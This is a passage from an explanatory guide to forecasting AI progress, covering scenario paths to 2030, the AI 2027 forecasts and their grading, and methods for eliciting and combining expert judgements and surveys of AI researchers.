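Another problem was that models differed in their climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. In the models available for the IPCC's 2021 assessment, it ranged from 1.8°C to 5.6°C. Several models were above 5°C, largely because of how they represented clouds, but evidence from recorded warming and ancient climates made such high values unlikely. The IPCC put the best estimate at 3°C, with a range of 2°C to 5°C.

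Earlier assessments had mostly weighted the models equally. This time the IPCC combined the model results with other evidence, so the "hot" models had less influence on its temperature projections. In 2022 Hausfather and colleagues warned that researchers who still took simple averages of all the models would overstate future warming.

The hot models remained useful for some purposes. A model that warms too fast may still simulate rainfall well in a world that is 2°C warmer, so researchers can report what happens at 2°C and separately estimate when warming will reach that level.

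### What carries over to AI

AI forecasters can use that last method directly. They can analyze what happens to programmers' jobs once AI agents complete month-long tasks separately from when agents will do so. The analysis of jobs still has value if the expected date changes. Forecasters can also run several models on the same assumptions about computing power, and give less weight to models that fit the past badly.

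Much of the rest doesn't transfer to AI. The physics behind climate models holds even at temperatures nobody has yet recorded. AI has no counterpart to that physics, so the link between computing power and AI ability might not hold outside the range of past data. Climate scientists can also test their models on more than a century of temperature records, while METR's series of time horizons begins in 2019.

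There are also few AI forecasting models to compare, and they are closely related. Tom Davidson's model built on Cotra's, and several forecasts rely on METR's measurements. Climate models share some code too, but dozens of teams build them. Sarma and colleagues recommend testing influential AI forecasting models as rigorously as climate models, by challenging their core assumptions and comparing their predictions with outcomes. They add that the people doing this should be independent of the organisations whose future they are predicting.

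### Four paths to 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers by experts from many countries, begins its projections with the inputs to AI. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Over four years, the lower rate would make training 16 times as efficient, and the higher rate about 1,300 times. A projection that assumes only that algorithms will keep improving therefore leaves open an 80-fold difference in training efficiency.

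A projection also depends on its starting year. Training computation grows 125-fold by 2030 in the report's summary, about 3,000-fold in its main text, and 10,000-fold in a technical supplement. At a rate of fivefold a year, 125-fold growth takes three years and 3,000-fold takes about five. The 10,000-fold figure is measured from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

By 2030 the largest training run would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity. The experts think power and chip production probably won't stop the growth before then. They are less sure about funding. The largest training runs cost about $500 million in computing and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion, so companies could cut back sharply if revenue disappoints.

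The report then gives four paths from a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), attaches a growth assumption to each path.

| Path | What has to happen | Growth in task length | AI systems in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Larger training runs stop paying off, inputs run short or investment drops | One more doubling, then none | Do tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human help |
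| Progress slows | Developers only partly fix weaknesses such as learning on the job, and investors see lower returns | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | Useful assistants on well-defined tasks of hours or days |
| Progress continues | Computing power and data keep growing, and developers overcome current weaknesses | Doublings continue at the current pace | Do many digital tasks that take people a month |
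| Progress accelerates | Researchers make breakthroughs, and AI contributes more and more to AI development | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks |

A small change in the last growth assumption has a very large effect. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then:

time for n doublings = d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

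The OECD paper's dates imply that its fastest path needs about 20 doublings, starting from a doubling time of seven months.

| How much shorter each doubling is | Time for 20 doublings | Date in the OECD paper |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23 months | 2027 |
| 10% | 5 years | 2030 |
| 3% | 9 years | 2034 |
| No change | 12 years | 2037 |

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and describe the projections as illustrative. The fastest path reaches human-level AI in 2030 largely because of this figure, which nobody measured. It is better to read that path as showing that human-level AI by 2030 would require a marked acceleration.

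The slowest path went out of date almost immediately. It capped progress at tasks twice as long as the longest that AI could then complete with a 50% success rate. The paper gives the length of that longest task as 217 minutes in one place and 137 in another. One may be a slip, since 137 minutes is 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as the paper, is more than twice either figure. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than this path assumed.

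Definitions can also shift the dates. The OECD paper defines a month as all the hours in a calendar month, which is over four times as long as the 167 working hours that Kwa and colleagues use. If the doubling time is seven months, that difference alone shifts the projected date by 15 months.

Other groups have published similar sets of scenarios. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five, grouped by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, lists the IPCC's current pathways among the models for its scenarios. The OECD's document and the safety report contain the same four paths because the two teams worked on them together, so the overlap is not independent confirmation.

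### The conditions behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is far more specific than any of these paths, and follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through each stage of its research. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, says they wanted it to be as plausible as that level of detail allowed. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but working through a specific case can reveal things that a vague description leaves out.

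Each uncertain step added to a story makes the whole story less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a story has ten turning points and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones did. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so a reader can find every step likely and still be right to expect that the whole story won't happen.

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts separately. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system so capable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

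In its second-quarter update, the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without being slowed by, for example, government intervention. The group's supporting documents had previously implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Readers outside the group could not have known which assumption the forecasts used.

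Readers who want an unconditional forecast now have to estimate the chance of a slowdown themselves. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. A reader who sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date would multiply 60% by 0.7 to get 42%.

The group's preferred method now starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2x today, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If present uplift were only 1.04x, which he considers roughly the lowest value consistent with METR's experiments, the same calculation would give 44 months. His estimate also draws on surveys of Anthropic's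 staff, who he thinks probably overestimate their own speedup.

Two other methods, based on time horizons and on company revenue, give similar dates. Kokotajlo treats the agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the same three people chose the inputs for every method, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own inputs. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

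### Grading the scenario

An advantage of a detailed scenario is that people can check it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared 15 quantitative predictions with events and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of the predicted June.

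The overall figure also depends on how one combines the results. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58% to 66%. Treating each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group prefers the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which would otherwise dominate the result.

You can convert a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's waiting time by the pace. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a rapid takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The start of 2027 was then 21 months away. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which would move the start of the takeoff to late 2027 and, by the same method, its end to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group put the takeoff at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

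By the second-quarter update, the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. Progress may not have sped up, because the group had also dropped older predictions from the comparison, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The update also recorded a clear miss, since the scenario had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026 and the group saw no sign that this had happened.

The grades provide little evidence about the scenario's most important claim, that AI research will accelerate dramatically in 2027, because the predictions about 2025 could come true whether or not that happens. Likewise, a good match with RCP8.5 in the early years could not settle what would happen later.

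### Criticism of the model

In June 2025, a pseudonymous blogger called titotal published the best-known criticism of the scenario's timeline model, focusing on the version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Under the formula above, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes five months, the time horizon becomes infinite in just over four years, whether AI can do one-minute or one-hour tasks today. The starting measurement, which was the best evidence in the model, therefore hardly affected the date. Titotal also found little support for this curve in the data and objected that a graph the authors had shared did not match their model.

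The authors accepted that the graph was wrong. The error affected their later grading. The 80% time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown on the original graph, but 1.04 times the pace shown on a corrected one. They still expect some acceleration. They argue that an AI system that can do any coding task a person can, however long, has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach.

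The AI Futures Project has since conceded much of the broader point. It now lists disagreement about the shape of the curve among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons, and gives most weight to uplift instead. The old model's median for a slightly stronger milestone was December 2028, but Lifland had put his own at 2030 because he suspected that the model contained unknown mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

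The criticism seems right about the old model, since a date that barely changes with the data isn't a forecast from the data. But the criticism doesn't show that the date was wrong. Even the forecasters who contributed to the original timeline work disagreed by more than a single storyline can convey. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-authored the work, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the others did.

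### From branches to a probability

Forecasters can keep such disagreements visible by splitting the future into branches. They give each branch a weight, estimate the chance of the event within it, and add up the products:

chance of the event = sum of (weight of branch × chance of the event in that branch)

Suppose a ministry asks whether AI agents will handle most of its routine software maintenance by the end of 2029. The forecaster defines the branches by the average yearly rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Slow is under 10 points, steady is 10 to 20 and fast is over 20. All the numbers in this example are invented.

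| Branch | Weight | Chance of the event | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Steady | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Fast | 25% | 75% | 18.75% |
| Total | 100% | | 32% |

A colleague who expects faster progress might move 15 points of weight from steady to fast. The weights become 25%, 35% and 40%, and the total rises to 39%. If the two disagree about the total, they can see whether their difference is over the pace of AI or over what the ministry would do with it.

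The table also shows which estimates are most worth refining. Raising the chance in the steady branch from 25% to 40% adds 7.5 points, as much as the colleague's change of weights did. Tripling the chance in the slow branch adds only one point.

New data can change the weights. Suppose the index rises quickly for a year, and the forecaster judges this twice as likely in the fast branch as in the steady one, and four times as likely as in the slow one. Multiplying the original fast, steady and slow weights by 4, 2 and 1, then rescaling them to total 100%, gives 44%, 44% and 11%. The chance of the event rises to 45%.

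The calculation works only if the branches cover every possibility and don't overlap. Hobbs and colleagues say that their four paths are not exhaustive, so forecasters should not simply attach weights to them. It also helps to define the branches by something other than the event being forecast. If "fast" meant "AI takes over most software maintenance", the 75% would be meaningless.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

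The OECD paper assigns no probabilities because it considers the future too uncertain. The experts interviewed for it expected performance in 2030 to match the slowing or continuing path, but all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. The Centre for Future Generations chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* partly to provoke thought. This is a different reason for caution about assigning probabilities, because a scenario can be worth discussing for its strangeness, and a low probability might lead people to skip it.

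Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise planners to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools" rather than precise estimates to optimise around. Military planners, for example, prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would have severe consequences. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts to answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment policy. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether any action would change that chance.

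This is good advice for emergency plans, but it isn't a guide to how much to spend on each one. Unstated judgements about probability may also influence the choice of scenarios. The RAND review itself largely assumes that investment and improvement will continue. It calls another AI winter plausible but doesn't develop a scenario of lasting stagnation.

Climate scientists argued about this in 2001. Stephen Schneider complained that if experts gave no probabilities for emissions scenarios, users would invent their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, which don't have probabilities in the way that natural processes do. The history of RCP8.5 suggests that Schneider was right about the users. Readers of the UK government's scenarios could also invent their own probabilities. The five scenarios are split unevenly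 among three trajectories, so a reader who treats every scenario as equally likely will give more weight to the trajectories with more scenarios.

It seems best to give probabilities to a few broad branches but not to detailed scenarios, which are all improbable. The exception is a condition that the reader controls, which is better left without a probability. A government deciding whether to limit the computing power used to train AI needs a separate forecast for each choice, because averaging the two would require guessing what the government will decide.

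## Asking experts where measurements run out

To replace the invented numbers in the ministry example, a forecaster would need to estimate how fast AI will improve and how likely the ministry would be, at each pace, to hand over its software maintenance by the end of 2029. Trend data help with the first estimate, but nobody has measured how long the ministry takes to change its security rules, or how well future agents will handle thirty-year-old code that only two people understand. For these questions, the forecaster has to ask experts.

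Expert judgement adds less where good data exist. An expert asked to guess METR's next time-horizon estimate will probably extend the line on METR's chart, which the forecaster could have done alone. The expert is more useful for judging whether something not on the chart, such as a chip shortage, will change the trend.

### Choosing people and writing the question

Someone who builds coding agents may know nothing about government procurement, and the ministry's programmers may never have used the latest agents. Recruiting both is better than searching for one person with both kinds of knowledge. Groups of about 10 to 20 are common, since a discussion gets harder to run as the group grows and each extra person adds less.

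How researchers choose a panel can influence its answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts, of whom 99% had worked on AI risk for at least two years. This is a sensible requirement for people who rate risks, but people who think the risks are small seldom spend two years working on them, so the panel probably leans towards concern. Of the experts whose region is known, 79% were in North America or Europe and two people were in Africa. Only 4% of those with a known employer worked at a leading AI company. Readers can allow for these leanings because the researchers published the figures.

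Experts also need a clearly defined question. "Will AI handle most of our maintenance?" is too vague. A better question is "In the last quarter of 2029, will AI agents close more than half of the ministry's maintenance tickets without a person writing any code?", as long as the ministry keeps a log of its tickets to check the answer against.

Even a clear question can push people towards an answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) cites an extreme case in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some other very unlikely events gave much lower estimates, and answers to different versions of the question differed by a factor of nearly a million. When resources allow, a forecaster should give two versions of an important question to different people and report both results.

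### Ranges first, then discussion

The IDEA protocol is a good default for a small group. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and answers it privately. For a quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. Finally, they say how confident they are that the truth lies between the two ends.
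2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows everyone the answers without names and asks what could explain the highest and lowest. The group looks for misread questions and missing evidence, and doesn't have to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately answers again.
4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second answers, usually by giving each expert equal weight.

Experts are asked for their best guess late because people who start with one tend to stay close to it and give too narrow a range. Asking for the lowest value first makes them consider, before they commit to a date, how the event could happen early.

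Experts choose the confidence levels for their own ranges, so the analyst has to convert the ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert's best guess for some milestone is 2030, with a range of 2028 to 2034 and 60% confidence. To get an approximate 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80 ÷ 60. The two years below become 2.7 and the four years above become 5.3, so the new range runs from about spring 2027 to spring 2035. This adjustment is crude, but without it the analyst could treat two identical ranges as equivalent when the experts had very different confidence in them.

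When the question is whether an event will happen, experts can give a lowest, highest and best probability instead. The lowest and highest are harder to interpret, because even if the event happens, nobody can tell whether its probability was inside the range.

The older Delphi method also uses anonymous answers and revision, but the experts usually exchange written reasons instead of talking. The study of 272 experts used this method. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, it ran for three rounds in late 2025, and the experts could see their peers' reasoning after each round.

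Forecasters' estimates don't always converge when they revise them. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), forecasters revised their answers in teams over four stages. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the spread of superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among subject experts grew by 35%. On a related question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the experts' spread tripled. A facilitator who pressed for agreement would have hidden this disagreement. A forecast should report disagreement that remains after a long discussion, because it is a finding in its own right.

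In tests of the IDEA protocol by its developers, the answers experts gave after discussion were usually more accurate than their first ones. Those tests mostly used questions whose answers became known within months. Discussion seems likely to catch misreadings of a question about 2040 too, but nobody has shown that it makes such distant forecasts more accurate.

### Weighting experts by their test results

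The mathematician Roger Cooke developed another approach, the classical model, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The experts answer these first. A question might ask how many security patches the ministry installed last year. The analyst knows the answers, and the experts know the subject but not the exact figures. For each question, the expert gives three values, which the true figure has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

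These three values divide the possible answers into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true answers fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The calibration score is roughly the chance that such an expert would do at least this badly through luck alone:

calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ))

N is the number of test questions, pᵢ is the expected share of true answers in bin i, and sᵢ is the actual share. χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, commonly used to test whether counts differ from expected values by more than chance would explain.

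An expert could get a high calibration score with uselessly wide ranges, so there is also an information score, averaged over the questions:

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of the full range of possible values that falls in the expert's bin i. With the middle value at the interval's centre, the score is about 0.4 if the expert's 90% interval covers the middle half of that range, and about 1.8 if it covers the middle tenth.

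The weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff get nothing:

weight = calibration × information, or 0 if calibration is below the cutoff

The analyst then rescales the weights so they add up to 100%. In this invented example, three experts each answer ten test questions and the analyst applies no cutoff.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Share of weight |
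|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 59% |
| Ben | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 41% |
| Carla | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.3% |

Carla gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten answers fell outside her 90% intervals, so she has almost no influence. Calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds, which information scores seldom do, so experts can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges. Ben's three misses reduce his influence much less, because it is hard to tell moderate overconfidence from bad luck with only ten questions.

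Researchers dispute whether such weights beat equal ones. Weights that come from a set of test questions will look good on those questions, so a fair comparison has to hold some back. Robert Clemen (2008) did this with 14 earlier studies, leaving out one question at a time, and found no clear advantage for Cooke's weights. Cooke objected that this procedure is biased against his weights, because leaving out the question an expert got most wrong raises that expert's weight just before the test on that question. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke held back larger groups of questions from 33 newer studies, and Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in most of the studies. The evidence now seems to favour Cooke's weights somewhat, although much of it comes from people who use the method.

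The harder problem in AI is finding suitable test questions. An expert who predicts next month's benchmark scores to within a few points has shown that they follow benchmarks closely, but not that they can predict when general AI will arrive. The ministry's question concerns software it already runs, so ten good test questions should be easy to write, and Cooke's weights are worth trying. For questions about general AI, weighting experts equally is easier to defend.

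### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts give the ministry's event probabilities of 5%, 20% and 60%. Three common ways of combining them give different results.

| Method | Calculation | Result | If the lowest answer were 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (5 + 20 + 60) ÷ 3 | 28% | 27% |
| Median | The middle answer | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Cube root of 0.053 × 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.27, then 0.27 ÷ 1.27 | 21% | 7% |

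Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% is odds of 0.25.

The mean makes sense if you think one of the experts is right but have no idea which. It also keeps related forecasts consistent. The mean probabilities of an event happening in 2027, in 2028 and in 2029 add up to the mean probability of it happening by the end of 2029, which is not generally true of the other methods. Its weakness is that one very high answer can raise it a lot when the other experts give low probabilities.

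A single extreme answer has little effect on the median. If an expert who answered 60% had misread the question and changed the answer to 25%, a median of 20% would stay the same. But the median also discards information, because it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle, even when the experts have good reasons for them.

The geometric mean of odds works better with new evidence. Suppose a pilot project succeeds, and everyone agrees that this doubles the odds. The three probabilities become 10%, 33% and 75%, with a mean of 39%. But if the analyst instead doubles the odds of the original 28% mean, the result is 44%. The mean therefore depends on whether the experts learn about the pilot before or after the analyst combines their answers. The geometric mean of odds is 35% either way. Its drawback is that a single expert who is almost certain the event won't happen can pull the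 result far down, to 7% in the last column of the table, and an answer of exactly 0% would make it zero.

None of these methods can produce a combined forecast higher than the highest individual one, even when the evidence supports it. If three experts would each have said 50%, but each says 60% because of a separate piece of evidence, the evidence together supports 77%. AI experts mostly read the same papers and charts, so raising the combined forecast this way would usually overstate what they know.

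The choice of method for combining forecasts sometimes matters little. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Atkinson recombined published forecasts of AGI using the geometric mean of odds. He got a median of 2043 and described the results as pretty similar to those of the original method. A forecaster can calculate the result of each method in a minute. If the results would lead to different decisions, the reader should see the individual answers. Otherwise, there is no need to argue about which method to use.

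### What AI researchers said, and what they were asked

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied. Some estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming science continues without major disruption. Others estimated when all occupations would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people.

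| When researchers answered | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are so far apart. Only the question about tasks mentioned science continuing without disruption. People asked about occupations had also just considered specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. That may have reminded them of difficulties that the word "task" didn't bring to mind.

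Sarma and colleagues write that the date for occupations depends on economic deployment as well as capability. But both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some of the researchers who answered may have overlooked it, which would explain part of the gap.

Researchers also gave different dates depending on how they had to express their answers. Half were given fixed years and estimated the chance that machines could do every task within, for example, 10 or 20 years. The other half were given fixed probabilities and estimated the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group put an even chance 34 years away, at about 2057, and the second put it 17 years away, at about 2040. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. The headline date of 2047 lies between the two answers, and the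 17-year gap between them is larger than the 13-year shift from 2060.

That shift is still probably real. Even the later of the two answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022, and in 2023 researchers from the two venues surveyed the year before gave answers close to those of the full sample. The size of the shift is less certain. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Researchers seem to have revised their forecasts for the distant goal far more than for the narrower tasks leading to it.

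Grace and colleagues arrived at 2047 by fitting a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers, averaging all the curves and finding where the average crossed 50%, so the year is not the median researcher's answer. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. His own analysis also combined the questions about tasks and occupations. According to a machine-written summary posted under *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, the median expert in this analysis gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts gave anything from 1% to 60% for 2048.

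Reporting both dates, each with the wording of its question, is clearer than combining the questions. Combining them prevents people from quoting only the earlier date, but if one group misunderstood its question, that error carries into the combined result.

The researchers didn't realise how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Some also found the questions difficult. In 196 cases, people gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for an event that can only happen once, and the team removed those answers.

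Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that AI Impacts collected the answers to the newest survey in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The date of 2042 therefore reflects what researchers thought before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when even the best systems had time horizons of under an hour. The article also reports that 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied, and that the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

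Older surveys are difficult to add to this series. Müller and Bostrom's survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), found an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, gave 2061, but it used a more demanding definition of the term (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017), so the later date doesn't show that experts had become more pessimistic.

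### Who answers and who declines

About 15% of the people Grace and colleagues reached in 2023 took part in their survey, and about 10% did in 2024. Low response rates are normal for large surveys of experts, but they bias the results if the people who decline hold different views. Suppose the 15% who answer give an average chance of 50% by some year, and the other 85% would have given 40%. The average for the whole group would then be 41.5%, not 50%. Inviting ten times as many people would not correct this error if the same kinds of people declined.

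Grace and colleagues described their survey vaguely in the invitation so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to reply. They also tested a $50 payment on a small group and extended it to everyone when it raised the response rate. They looked for signs that respondents differed from the other people invited, and found nothing that would change the results much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings about the method have led people to underrate the surveys.

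These checks can't account for people who were never on the list. According to the 2024 survey paper, staff at leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues that supplied the names. Such staff have seen unreleased systems, so the survey may lack some of the best-informed people. But their money and careers are also tied to fast progress, so it is hard to say whether including more of them would make the average forecast more accurate.

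*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey were among the 100 most-cited AI researchers. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence and had been the most willing to reply. People who attend such a conference have presumably already decided that general AI is worth working on.

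Small surveys with loose definitions can produce striking results. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% of them (23 people) said AGI already exists. The definition only required a system to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-educated person, so their answer doesn't conflict much with a forecast that machines will outperform people at everything in the 2040s.

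### Asking the same people again

When each survey reaches different people, a change in the average may come from a change in who replied. A panel avoids this by returning to the same people. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the two methods gave different results. Researchers newly contacted in 2019 gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, close to the 2058 that the paper gives for the 2016 survey. But among people who had taken part in 2016 and answered again, the date moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076.

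Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the largest panel of this kind on AI. It includes economists, policy researchers, AI scientists and superforecasters. Members of the public answer the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and had to explain their answers. Their answers are therefore probably more considered than those in a mass survey.

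The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. Its main definition of AGI is a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

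The date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. To get the overall chance, multiply by 80%.

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50 ÷ 80), which happens around 2057 if the conditional chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. Leaving out the condition therefore makes the experts' forecast look about seven years earlier than it is.

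In this invented example, the median chance of arrival is 80% and the median conditional chance is 50%. Multiplying them gives 40%, which is only approximate because the product of two medians isn't necessarily the median of the products.

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if so | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Eva | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Farid | 90% | 90% | 81% |
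| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' overall chances is 20%. With other answers, multiplying the medians could give a figure that is too low. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon are easier to check. The median expert gave an even chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. The longest 80% time horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings. At METR's longest doubling time, 196 days, AI would reach eight hours in August 2027. The experts either expected a sharp slowdown or had not worked out what the trend implied. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey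 was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Another complication is that the AGI question asks what the panel will believe, which gives it a clear answer but makes the forecast partly about opinion. AGI could exist for a year before most panellists agreed that it did, or they could agree too soon.

Readers can easily lose track of what a survey asked. The Forecasting Research Institute showed its panel of experts descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticises the question for making panellists choose among only three scenarios. Another critic noticed that the question asked what share of the panel would pick each scenario, but the institute had reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. Someone who expects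 23% of the panel to pick a scenario may think the scenario has a 5% or 50% chance of happening. The institute corrected its report to match the question.

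## Separating evidence from the skill of those who use it

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AI an even chance of completing eight-hour tasks by 2030, although METR's published trend pointed to 2027. If they are wrong, it won't be because they lacked data. Other forecasters reason well but get the answer wrong because a company did not publish the decisive test result.

A correct forecast is just as hard to interpret. Suppose three people each gave a 90% chance that a new model would pass a certain test by June, and it did. One had seen the model before its release, one had reasoned from public data, and one had guessed. Someone choosing whom to ask next time needs to know how each person arrived at 90%, because the one who saw the model early may have lost access to the company by then, and the one who guessed will probably do worse.

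### What a forecaster has to be good at

Forecasting AI takes at least four skills, and a forecaster who lacks one of them can misuse perfectly sound evidence.

| Skill | What it is for | A mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI | Judging what a measurement shows about a system | Reading a 12-hour time horizon as 12 hours of unsupervised work |
| Statistics | Judging how much the data can support | Treating two measures with the same weakness as independent confirmation |
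| Calibration | Turning the strength of the evidence into a probability | Saying 95% about things that happen 70% of the time |
| Question design | Fixing the event and the rule for deciding whether it happened | Giving a precise probability for "general AI" and leaving readers to define it |

Few people have all four. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI researchers know the subject but have no special training in forecasting, while superforecasters are generalists who have outstanding records on past questions but lack the researchers' knowledge of AI. They found no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group's forecasts about general AI.

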